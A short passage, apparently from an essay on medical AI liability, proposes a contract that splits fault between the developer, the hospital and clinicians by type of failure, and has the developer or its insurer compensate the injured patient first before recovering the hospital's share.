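A contract can assign much of the liability according to the type of failure. The developer would pay for wrong decisions within the operating domain, and the hospital for misuse, poor monitoring and a missing fallback. Clinicians would be responsible for decisions they had the time and information to make. The contract could have the developer or its insurer compensate the patient first and then recover the hospital's share, so that she does not have to work out which of them failed.
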